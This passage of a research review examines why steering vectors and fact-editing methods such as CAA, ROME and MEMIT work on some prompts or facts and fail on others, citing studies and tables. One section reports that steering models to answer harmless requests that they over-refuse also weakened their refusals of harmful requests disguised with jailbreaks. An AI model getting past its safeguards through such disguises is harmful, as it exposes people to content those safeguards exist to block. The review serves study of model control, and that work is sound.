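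The benefit extended to another control method, further training on human preferences, which lowered the toxicity score to 27.5 for the model trained with 10% toxic text, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Li and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could identify toxic text slightly more accurately from the activations of the model trained with 25% toxic text, which suggests that this model had a clearer toxicity feature.

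Steered toxicity was lowest with 10% toxic text and rose with larger shares, although it stayed below that of the clean model. The experiment covers only one concept in a small model, so the best share could be very different for other concepts or models.

### Separating frequency from variety

Adding 4chan posts gave the models both more toxic text and more kinds of it, so the experiment doesn't show whether frequency or variety made the difference. Merullo and colleagues' counts have the same problem, because a fact that appears in 1,000 documents usually appears in many different sentences. The researchers suspect that how a fact is presented has little effect, but they did not test this.

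In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues isolated the effect of frequency by training tiny language models on 12 fixed sequences of symbols, four of which were rarer than the rest. Each layer had only four activations to represent the 12 sequences, so the features had to overlap. They measured each feature's overlap as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's. As the rare sequences became more common, the overlap of their features fell towards the average for the other sequences, about 0.8.

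Overlap between features causes side effects, as overlap between inputs did in the example of France and Italy. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.8, moving the activations 10 units along one moves them 8 units along the other. Repeating the same examples more often can therefore make a feature easier to change without side effects, at least in a very small model, although Li and colleagues did not test edits on these models.

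The CoinRun experiment changed the variety of training levels, because agents with fewer levels saw the same ones repeatedly. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated variety from the amount of data more carefully. They trained image classifiers on pictures with two labelled properties, such as shape and colour, and controlled which combinations appeared in training. With four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% on new combinations. Adding combinations helped much more, even when the total number of pictures stayed the same.

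Variety also changed how the networks represented the pictures. When training included more than about 75% of the possible combinations, the activations for a red square were close to the sum of one vector for "red" and another for "square". If the activations are exactly this sum, the difference between red and blue is the same for every shape, so a steering vector computed from squares should also work on circles. With less variety, the difference may depend on the shape, and the vector may not work on other shapes.

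Uselis and colleagues did not test any edits, so this consequence for steering remains a prediction. But their results suggest why a probe can succeed where steering fails. When training included only about 25% of the combinations, a linear classifier could identify both properties from the activations almost perfectly, even though the activations were still far from a simple sum.

No test of edits to facts in language models has yet separated the effect of frequency from that of variety. The synthetic biographies in *Physics of Language Models* (2023) could be used for such a test, because they present the same facts about invented people either in one fixed text or in several versions with different wording and sentence order. One model could be trained on a single version repeated five times, and another on five versions shown once each. Both models would see each fact equally often, so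 any difference in causality between them would come from variety.

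## Why a steering vector works on some prompts and backfires on others

Hernandez and colleagues calculated a separate change to the activations for each pair of facts, whereas a steering vector adds the same numbers on every prompt. Tests on thousands of prompts show that steering vectors are often unreliable, and one common kind pushes a model the wrong way on about a third of the prompts.

### How contrastive activation addition builds a vector

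Most of these tests use contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. CAA starts with questions that have two possible answers, labelled A and B, one of which shows the target behaviour. For short-sightedness, a question might offer a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. The researchers run the model twice on each question, once with the letter of the short-sighted answer already filled in and once with the letter of the patient answer. They record the activations at that letter in one layer, subtract one run from the other, and average over all the questions:

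```
v   =  average over questions of
       a(question, matching answer) − a(question, other answer)
```

Here a( ) stands for the recorded activations. As with other steering vectors, researchers add v at the same layer, multiplied by a chosen strength. A strength of 1 adds the average difference between the activations for the two answers. Researchers choose the layer by testing all of them on questions set aside for this, and a layer near the middle usually works best.

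The two runs have the same question, so the subtraction removes its topic and wording, but not the letter. Researchers randomise which letter goes with the behaviour, so the effects of A and B should cancel in the average.

CAA involves two sets of data that are easy to confuse. One is the model's training text, which was about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2. The other is the building set, the few hundred questions from which researchers compute the vector. In papers on steering, "out-of-distribution" usually describes a prompt that is unlike the building set, even though such prompts could be very common in the model's training data.

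A steering vector can be built from a small set of examples. Braun compared vectors built from small samples with vectors built from 500 pairs of answers. For most behaviours, 150 pairs were enough to produce a vector that pointed in almost the same direction as the 500-pair vector (cosine similarity above 0.95). A vector that fails on many prompts is therefore unlikely to be just a noisy estimate of a better one.

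### How widely the effect varies

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion. They used 40 sets of questions, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or attitude to its own goals. For each question, they measured the log-odds of the matching answer against the other one at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 2 means that adding the vector at a strength of 1 raises the log-odds by about 2, while a negative slope means that the vector backfires and makes the matching answer less likely.

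This measure helps separate coverage from the baseline. In Bigelow and colleagues' model, steering shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, so every question should have the same slope, whatever its baseline. But the slopes varied widely within every behaviour, and for several behaviours nearly half were negative. Some behaviours had two clusters of questions, and the vector pushed one of them the wrong way. A constant shift may therefore fit the average over many questions but not the individual ones.

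The choice of layer doesn't explain the failures. When Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the behaviours that responded worst, the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used.

The answer letters explain some of the variation. Although the building sets were balanced, the slope often depended on whether the matching answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No". On questions about accepting a neutral change of goals, the vector worked better when the matching answer was B, but on questions about whether the model knows it is a language model, it worked better when the answer was A. A simple preference for one letter would change the baseline but could leave the slope the same, so correcting that preference would not solve the problem. The letters accounted for much of the variation in slopes for some behaviours, but for others most of it remained unexplained.

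### What happens when the prompt changes

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts, such as telling the model that humans are not watching it. They built vectors with one kind of prompt and applied them with another. Behaviours that responded well to steering with the original prompts usually responded well with the new ones (a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the average effect was smaller with the new prompts, especially for Qwen.

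A steering vector's effect on new prompts, relative to that of a vector built from those prompts, tended to be larger when the unsteered model answered the original and new prompts similarly. The link was weak, and the correlation between the gap in unsteered behaviour and the relative effect was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen.

Braun's thesis summarises this as vectors working best where the model already shows the target behaviour, but the measurement doesn't support a claim that strong. A vector could also carry over well between two kinds of prompt on which the model *rarely* shows the behaviour, because the unsteered answers would be similar too. Either way, as Tan and colleagues point out, the result is inconvenient. Overseers often want a model to do something it doesn't normally do, and an instruction that changes its usual behaviour a lot may also make an existing vector less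 effective.

Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77), although the models differ in size, design and training data. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the set of questions. The similarity between the models makes it unlikely that quirks in one model's training data explain the results. Uneven coverage of behaviours in the training data could still explain them, because both developers probably used a lot of similar text from the web, which may cover some behaviours better than others.

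### When the examples disagree

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the data used to build the vectors. They studied 36 of the same behaviours in Llama 2, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other questions. Depending on the behaviour, the vector pushed the model's answers the wrong way on between 3% and 50% of the test questions.

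For each pair used to build the vector, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the pair's difference in activations and the finished vector. High similarities mean that the pairs' differences point in similar directions. Behaviours with higher similarities had larger average effects and fewer questions on which the vector backfired.

The lengths of the differences support the same conclusion. Two differences of equal length that point in opposite directions average to zero. Braun found that individual differences were about twice as long as their average, the steering vector, for the behaviours easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. Within each behaviour, most of the differences had similar lengths, so they varied mainly in direction rather than in size.

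Reliability also depended on how well the vector's direction separated the two kinds of answer. Braun and colleagues placed all the activations along the line that joins the two averages and calculated

```
d′  =  (distance between the two averages) / (typical spread around them)
```

If the averages are 2 units apart and the spread is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the two groups hardly overlap. If the spread is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Vectors were more reliable for behaviours with a higher d′.

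In the thesis, Braun also trained linear classifiers to separate the two kinds of answer, and they succeeded even for behaviours where the groups overlapped heavily along the vector's direction. This doesn't show that a better direction was available, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. With so many numbers and so few examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even if the labels are random. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* makes a related distinction between information that is merely present in the activations and information that lines up with the model's output.

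Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing the questions used to build steering vectors, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour. The resulting vectors for a single behaviour could be very different, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The seven versions worked about equally well on average, but each still backfired on 29 to 43% of questions. Braun and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in how the model represents the behaviour. However, all the test questions used the original format, which may have favoured vectors built from questions in that format.

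### Why one direction can't fit two encodings

A small example shows how a steering vector can backfire when the same switch in answers changes the activations differently on different prompts. Suppose a layer has two activations. Switching from the patient answer to the short-sighted one changes them by (2, 0) on prompts about money and by (−1, 1) on prompts about health. Suppose also that later layers respond to how far the activations have moved along d, the usual change for that kind of prompt. Adding a vector v then has (v·d)/(d·d) times the effect of switching the answer.

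| Share of building set about money | Vector | Effect on money prompts | Effect on health prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (2, 0) | 100% | −100% |
| 75% | (1.25, 0.25) | 62.5% | −50% |
| 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | 25% | 0% |
| 0% | (−1, 1) | −50% | 100% |

If three quarters of the building set is about money, the average effect on a similar mix of prompts is 34%, but the vector backfires on every health prompt. Increasing its strength makes the backfiring worse. With an equal mix of money and health, increasing the strength helps on money prompts but has no effect on health prompts.

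The model and the coverage of its training data are the same in every row of the table, and only the building set changes. The example therefore illustrates the rival explanation that a vector works best on the kind of input used to build it. The answer letters may work the same way, with "the matching answer is A" and "the matching answer is B" in place of money and health. Braun argues that the letter bias is one case of this wider disagreement about direction.

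Training coverage could also determine whether money and health prompts share a direction in the first place. Uselis and colleagues found that image classifiers represented a property more consistently when they were trained on it in more combinations with other properties. Similarly, a language model might develop one direction for short-sighted choices if its training text covers them in many settings, but several directions if it covers them in only a few.

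Neither Tan and colleagues nor Braun measured how often or in how many forms any behaviour appeared in training, and Meta hasn't published Llama 2's training text. Their work shows that the geometry of the activations predicts reliability, but only suggests that coverage shapes the geometry. Merullo and colleagues did count examples in the training data, but the edits they tested were specific to each pair of facts. The experiment that added 4chan posts to the training data changed coverage directly, but its reported result was average toxicity, which can hide prompts on which steering backfired.

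### When a push leaves the normal range

Steering can also fail because it produces activations that never occurred in training, so the later layers never learned how to respond to them.

Suppose a model represents the months as points on a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). The vector from January to April is (−1, 1), so adding it to January moves the date three months later. But adding it to April gives (−1, 2), which is far outside the circle and doesn't represent any month. Adding it to October gives July, which is three months *earlier*. Even for January, the vector only works at the right strength, because adding half of it gives (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle.

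*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tested this kind of problem in a language model whose predictions followed a distribution with a mean between 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100. Steering the activations in a straight line from one mean to another gave predictions that no longer fitted any such distribution. Moving them along the curve they normally lie on kept the predictions much closer to the target.

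It is less clear how much damage a large push does in general. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model's abilities decline as steering moves its activations away from the range learned in training, and Braun also offers this only as a hypothesis. According to Braun's summary of the original work on CAA, steering at strengths of +1 and −1 lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by only a couple of percentage points, while large strengths made open-ended text worse.

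Pushing too hard probably doesn't explain most of the backfiring in Braun's tests, though. At a strength of 1, the push was about half as long as a typical difference between two answers for the easiest behaviours, and less than a quarter as long for the hardest. Unusual activations don't always prevent control either, since the edits to the maze and Heist agents often worked despite using values far above normal.

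Adjusting the strength for each prompt can help, but it doesn't fix every failure. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that steering works by moving activations from one stable region to another, and tests this by steering a model from English to Chinese. Some activations, mainly those in the middle of an English word, never produced Chinese at any strength. The next piece of a half-finished word is usually almost certain, so these failures seem better explained by an extreme baseline than by poor coverage.

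### Side effects on disguised requests

A steering vector that has its intended effect can still have side effects, and these may appear only on unfamiliar prompts. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied models that refuse harmless requests, such as a request to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four models towards answering such requests, then checked whether the models still refused harmful ones, including some disguised with jailbreaks (text written to get around a model's safeguards).

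They tested five steering methods. The results below are for the mean-difference vector, which they built partly from examples of refusing harmful requests, to preserve that behaviour. The safety score is higher when an automated rater finds less harm in the responses. The last column shows what the score on disguised requests would have been if steering had shifted the log-odds there by the same amount as on plain harmful requests, treating the scores as probabilities:

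| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain requests | Safety, disguised requests | Disguised, if the shift were the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.76 |

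Steering did little harm on plain requests in most of the models, but it clearly weakened all four against jailbreaks, which disguise the request. In the two Llama models, the same shift in log-odds as on plain requests would produce most of the extra damage, because safety scores on disguised requests started lower. In Qwen and Gemma, steering seems to have affected disguised requests differently from plain ones. These predictions are rough because most of the changes on plain requests were too small to be statistically significant.

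Goyal and Daumé suggest that harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks resemble harmless ones inside the model. When they plotted Qwen's activations, the disguised requests lay much closer to the harmless ones than plain harmful requests did. If so, a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would also make it more willing to answer the disguised ones. But the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so it can't show whether the groups are separate in some other direction.

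The intended effect carried over to new prompts better than the safeguards did. On a second set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the same vectors raised the answer rate by 15 to 34 percentage points. Testing only whether a vector still has its intended effect on new prompts would therefore miss the damage.

The jailbreaks were unlike the 256 examples used to build the steering vector. Goyal and Daumé did not measure how often similar texts appeared in the models' training data, so their results don't show whether this frequency affects the side effects.

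### An agent that responds to words but not to vectors

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to redirect a language model as it made decisions. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid described in text. It typically wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning before each move.

The researchers examined the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning. From these, they could predict fairly well how settled the model was on a move (a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on the length of the reasoning). They then tried several ways of making it choose a different move:

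| Intervention | Chose the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same length | 3.6% |
| Copy a few dimensions from a run that favoured the move | 0% |
| Copy all the activations at the 12 tokens from such a run | 20.8% |
| Add a sentence saying that the move is correct | 62.5–100% |

The sentence worked every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. Its task was also easier than that of the other interventions, because it always named the model's second choice.

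This result is easier to understand given that the activations revealed how settled the model was, rather than which move it would make. In Sokoban, by contrast, Bush and colleagues could read the direction of a planned move from the activations, and their edits to that plan often worked. The edits to the language model also changed only 12 tokens, so the model could probably still use the rest of its reasoning, which supported the original move. Okcu and colleagues caution that other layers or directions might have worked better, and they had no direction known to work in this model for comparison.

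They did not measure training coverage either, but poor coverage of the situations themselves can't be the whole reason the vector failed. The model readily changed its move in response to a sentence, so it was able to choose differently in these situations.

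## Why common and rare facts resist editing in different ways

Steering studies rarely measure how well training covered the behaviour they try to change. Studies that edit a model's weights to change facts often do, because Wikipedia page views and document counts roughly indicate how much the training data contains about a subject. Some of these studies find that edits work worse on rare facts, while others find that they work worse on popular ones. The result depends partly on how the edit is tested and partly on whether the new answer is true.

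### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact into a layer

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which treats a middle layer of a language model as a store of keys and values. The key is a list of activations inside the layer at the last token of a subject's name. The value is the layer's output there, which later layers use to answer questions about the subject. A weight matrix W turns the key into the value. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME changes W so that the key for "Space Needle" produces a value that leads the model to answer "Paris".

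ROME gets the key k by averaging the activations at the end of the name over about 50 short random openings. It then searches for the value v* that makes "Paris" most probable, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The new weights are:

```
W′  =  W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)
```

Without C, this is the formula from the example about France and Italy. C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, so the frequency of features in text affects the edit directly. Suppose k = (1, 1), and the first activation is common in text and the second is rare, so C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without C, an input that shares only one of these activations gets 50% of the change. With C, an input that shares only the common activation gets 1%, and an input that shares only the rare one gets 99%. ROME therefore shifts side effects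 from common features to rare ones.

MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, edits many facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. ROME requires the key to return exactly v*. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, MEMIT relaxes this requirement and looks for the best compromise between installing new values and preserving old ones. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to a layer's weights as:

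```
Δ  =  (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹
```

The columns of K are the new keys, and the columns of M are the values they should return. For a single fact, the layer's output moves a fraction q/(1 + q) of the way to its target, where q = kᵀC⁻¹k. It moves 90% of the way if q is 9 and 50% if q is 1. Common features make q smaller, so MEMIT may change popular subjects less than rare ones if the popular subjects' keys consist of common features. The popularity studies below count page views, links or documents instead of measuring q, so they don't test this directly.

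Researchers usually test an edit in three ways. Direct success is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Paraphrase success is how often it gives that answer when the prompt is reworded. The third test checks for side effects by asking about other facts. Direct success alone can be misleading. In Meng and colleagues' test on 10,000 questions, fine-tuning one layer with a limit on how far each weight could move achieved 92.3% direct success but only 47.2% paraphrase success. Direct success is also a poor measure of which facts are hard for ROME to edit, because the search for v* maximises the probability of the new answer.

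### Edits to rare medical facts

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, took facts from a clinical database and counted how many documents in PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers, mentioned both the subject and the answer. They then edited models to give the answer in the database, so the new answers were true. Paraphrase success was slightly higher for more common facts:

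| Documents with subject and answer | ROME, direct | ROME, paraphrase | MEMIT, direct | MEMIT, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 98.0% | 68.4% | 86.2% | 47.4% |
| 10–99 | 98.1% | 70.1% | 89.2% | 48.2% |
| 100–999 | 98.6% | 72.5% | 89.0% | 51.5% |
| 1,000 or more | 98.7% | 72.5% | 89.9% | 50.0% |

The most common group has only 210 test facts, so its percentages could easily be off by several points. The next most common group has 1,103 and shows a similar improvement over the rarest group.

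These success rates don't show how much editing improved the models, which were already more accurate on the common facts. Before editing, the biomedical model BioMedLM was 23% less accurate on the rarest group than on the most common one, and after editing with ROME it was 16% less accurate. ROME raised its accuracy on the rarest group by about 52%. If that increase is relative, like the other two figures, both groups gained almost the same number of percentage points.

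Rare facts in this dataset are also more likely than common ones to have several correct answers. About 90% of the rarest group do, as when a database links hypertension to heart disease, stroke and kidney disease, but the test accepts only one answer. Before editing, the number of documents mentioning a fact made almost no difference to accuracy on facts with a single correct answer, so much of the apparent effect of rarity may come from the scoring. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning brought negligible gains on a set of mostly rare medical identifiers.

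### Edits to popular facts

In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) found that edits were less reliable for popular facts. They edited Llama 2 with ROME and MEMIT, using CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true answers with false ones. They measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in the Wikidata database, and the number of two-step paths between subject and answer in that database.

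Edits usually succeeded on the original prompt, and this success rate fell only slightly as facts became more popular. Success on paraphrased prompts fell much more. For the most popular facts on each of the three popularity measures, it was about 14%, 21% and 9% below average with ROME, and 11%, 13% and 7% below average with MEMIT.

The new answers were false, so the unedited model rarely gave them. But if false answers start out even less probable for popular subjects, the same increase in log-odds would make edits succeed less often on those subjects, as may have happened with the red key in Heist. Ma and colleagues did not match facts on their false answers' probability before editing, so their result does not rule out the baseline explanation.

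They also tested the same edits under more realistic conditions:

| Prompt | ROME, new answer | ROME, old answer | MEMIT, new answer | MEMIT, old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 74.7% | 2.2% | 78.2% | 2.0% |
| Direct, after a passage about the subject | 55.7% | 26.3% | 81.2% | 14.5% |
| User doubts the new answer | 16.9% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 33.9% |

The researchers had removed the old answer from the passage, which came from Wikipedia. The edited model still often gave the old answer, so the edit had not erased it. In a separate test, GPT-4 chatted with an edited model about topics related to each of 50 edits, and the edited model went back to the old answer in 38% of the conversations.

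Standard benchmarks may hide this problem because they contain few popular subjects. Many subjects in CounterFact get 100 to 1,000 page views a month, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for many subjects in ordinary question-answering datasets. Even with worked examples in the prompt, the unedited Llama 2 gave the true answer for only 57% of CounterFact's facts. For many of the others, the model may have had no firmly stored answer for the edit to override.

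Common facts were also harder to override in the *LMEnt* experiment, which put false statements in the prompt. A fact was easier to override in the final model if the model's answers about it had switched more often between right and wrong during training. This fits the idea that training can entrench a fact, although the experiment did not change any weights.

### The same edit before different contexts

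Popular and rare facts differ in many ways, so comparisons between them are hard to interpret. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by testing each edit several times with different text before the prompt. To create this text, they collected words linked in Wikidata to the subject, the old answer or the new answer, and had a language model write a short sentence around each word. If an edit changed Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, for example, the words would be linked to Jordan, basketball or soccer.

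They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT and counted an edit as successful if the model's continuation contained the new answer and never mentioned the old one. With no added text, 90.9% of the edits succeeded. With an added sentence, success depended on both what the word was linked to and how distinctive it was:

| Word in the added sentence | Linked to subject | Linked to old answer | Linked to new answer |
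|---|---|---|---|
| Common in the collection | 83.7% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Rare in the collection | 82.2% | 72.7% | 88.0% |

A word is "rare" here if it was linked to few of the facts in the collection, even if it is common in the model's training data. "English" appeared in the collection 10,664 times and "Magic Johnson" only once, though there is plenty of text about Magic Johnson on the web. The result therefore shows that distinctive reminders of the old answer weaken an edit, not that edits fail on prompts with unusual words.

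Adding a sentence that contained the old answer itself reduced success even more, to 46.4%. Part of this drop may come from the strict scoring, because a model can give the new answer and then mention the old one for another reason. For example, one edited model gave an actor's mother tongue as Dutch, as intended, but added that he had a good understanding of French, the old answer.

Other tests suggest that the particular words matter more than the presence of extra text. A word linked to the old answer lowered success about as much on its own as in a full sentence. Random words lowered success less than linked words did, especially when the text appeared as a message from the user, where success was 85.2% with random words and 73.9% with linked ones.

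Park and colleagues then changed MEMIT to search for a value that works after sentences about the subject, the old answer and the new answer, and to penalise differences between the resulting activations. This raised success from 72.7% to 83.1% after rare words linked to the old answer, and from 46.4% to 55.4% after the old answer itself. The failures therefore result partly from how MEMIT builds the edit, since it normally uses openings such as "The" and "Because", which have no connection to the old answer.

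### Why finding a fact does not show where to edit it

If a model still gives the old answer after an edit, the edit may have changed the wrong layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using causal tracing, the method that Meng and colleagues used to choose a layer. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's name until the model no longer gives the right answer. In one example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. The method then restores the original activations at one place in the network and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those activations carry the fact.

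Hase and colleagues used tracing to estimate where the model GPT-J stores 652 facts it knew, then edited each fact at several layers. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. Larger tracing effects did not generally predict more successful edits, although they should if it is best to edit a fact where the model stores it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer ROME normally edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

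These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation within layers for tracing to explain. However, the results were similar for paraphrases and side effects, for other editing methods, and for other goals, such as erasing a fact. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override information from another. This would explain how an edit can succeed on a direct prompt without removing the old answer. It also complicates the argument that common facts are easier to edit because they are stored in a clear location in the network. Training may give a fact a clearer representation, but an edit can apparently work without targeting the layer that tracing identifies.

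### Fame, familiarity and surprise

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum*, tried to separate a subject's popularity from the model's knowledge of a particular fact. They used about 2,000 questions from news quizzes. A fact was "famous" if its subject's Wikipedia page had many monthly views, and "known" if the model could already produce the answer under at least some settings. They tested MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a related method that restricts each change to directions that do not affect a chosen set of other facts:

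| Method and model | Famous | Obscure | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Llama 8B | 48% | 42% | 42% | 49% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3B | 64% | 55% | 67% | 73% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 8B | 88% | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3B | 82% | 76% | 82% | 87% |

Edits worked better on famous subjects but worse on known facts. Pan and colleagues conclude that fame gives an edit a clearer representation to work on, while existing knowledge resists overwriting. This would explain the conflicting results, but they define "known" in terms of the target answer, the one the edit is supposed to install. If the model could already produce that answer, the edit had less to overwrite. The lower success on known facts therefore needs another explanation, or a clearer account of what each edit changed.

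They also report fame and familiarity separately, so the table does not show how well edits work on facts that are both famous and known. Models probably know more facts about famous subjects, in which case each effect would partly hide the other. Obscure subjects also seem harder to edit partly because the edit used is too weak. Applying AlphaEdit five times raised success on obscure subjects in the larger model from 82% to 87%, while success on famous ones stayed at 88%.

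A fact may also be harder to edit when the new answer is surprising. Ge and colleagues found that improbable new answers tended to remain less probable after an edit. They also built 99 pairs of edits about categories, each with one specific edit, such as "a British Shorthair is a kind of dog", and one more general edit, such as "a cat is a kind of plant". The general statements were less probable before the edit in all three models. MEMIT also installed them less well in the two smaller models, but in GPT-J neither MEMIT nor ROME showed a difference.

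Cats are a more common topic than British Shorthairs, so this comparison mixes generality with popularity. A general edit also contradicts more of the model's other information. For example, calling a cat a plant conflicts with it being a pet that eats fish. Ge and colleagues also found that the old answer's probability did not predict success, which is evidence against the simplest form of entrenchment. But they measured success on the edited prompt, where the model's other information about the subject is least likely to interfere.

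### Damage to other facts

Editing a popular fact could also do more damage elsewhere, because more of the model's knowledge is connected to it. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 432,562 facts in which two facts are neighbours if they share a subject or an answer. Instead of ROME or MEMIT, they used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, to teach four recent models false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then checked facts up to five steps away in the network that the models had previously got right.

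Across all four models, about 36% of the previously correct answers became wrong. Popular answers, which many facts in the network share, were more likely to become wrong than rare ones. Changing a popular fact also tended to damage more of its neighbours, although this was clear in only one model. Similar names explained few of the errors.

Popular answers may be fragile simply because some of them are guesses. "United States" is a good guess for many questions about where something is, so a model may answer some of them correctly without firm knowledge, and those answers would be easy to disturb. But there is also evidence that well-covered knowledge is unstable. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of several models on updated facts. The models briefly learned facts about frequent entities and then lost them, while they hardly learned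 facts about rare entities.

The RippleEdits benchmark tests how editing one fact affects related facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) built one part of it from subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, to allow comparison between popular and obscure subjects. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 edits from this part. On facts about the subject that should have stayed the same, the editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit scored 22% and 60%. On facts that follow logically from the new one, they scored 19% and 21%. The test did not include obscure subjects, so it does not show whether popularity caused these poor results.

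Comparisons between methods on this benchmark also need care. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the benchmark scores only edits that pass an initial check. In its own tests, between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed, so each score was based on a different set of facts.

### Can two effects of training explain the results?

Appearing often in training could make a fact both easier and harder to edit. Merullo and colleagues found a link between joint appearances and successful edits, which suggests that frequent appearance may give the model a clearer representation of the subject. But it may also create more routes to the true answer, and editing a single key leaves most of them in place. For example, MEMIT has to edit "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately.

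The extra routes should help when the new answer is true and get in the way when it is false. For facts that are common in training, the two effects lead to different predictions:

| Measure | Clearer representation | More routes to the true answer | Results for common facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct success | Higher | Little change | Higher in Pan and colleagues' study, nearly flat for ROME in Yi and colleagues' study, slightly lower in Ma and colleagues' study |
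| Paraphrase success, true new answer | Higher | Higher | Slightly higher in Yi and colleagues' study |
| Paraphrase success, false new answer | Higher | Lower | Lower in Ma and colleagues' study |
| Damage to other facts | Less | More | More in Zhang and colleagues' study, no clear trend in Yi and colleagues' study |

Paraphrases give the most useful comparison. Yi and colleagues installed true answers and Ma and colleagues installed false ones, so the extra routes would produce the opposite results they found. Park and colleagues' results also fit, because a word linked to the old answer could activate a route that the edit left in place. Similarly, in the maze network, vectors that pushed the agent towards its usual corner worked, but those meant to pull it away did not.

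*LMEnt* supports only part of this explanation, because models were also less likely to accept a false answer that had often appeared with the subject. One possible reason is that a model trained on a lot of text about France and Rome has also learned that Rome is not the capital of France. Another is that popular subjects often appear with many other entities, so a false answer's frequent appearance with the subject may partly reflect the subject's popularity.

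The explanation was also proposed after the results were known, and the studies differ in other ways besides whether the new answer was true. Yi and colleagues used medical facts and counted documents, while Ma and colleagues used general facts and counted page views and links. A better test would edit both true and false answers into the same model, match those answers on their probability before the edit, and measure success on paraphrases. The *LMEnt* models would work well for this test because their index shows how often each subject appeared with each answer. If the two effects are real, higher frequency should raise paraphrase success for true answers and lower it for false ones.

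## Whether edits and steering carry over to languages with less training data

Comparing languages is cleaner than comparing popular and rare facts, because researchers can ask about the same fact in English, Czech and Chinese. Each language is also a clear region of input space, and a few developers have published how much of their training text was in each one. If the coverage hypothesis is right about frequency, edits and steering should work less well in languages with less training text, as long as the baselines match.

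### How much text each language supplies

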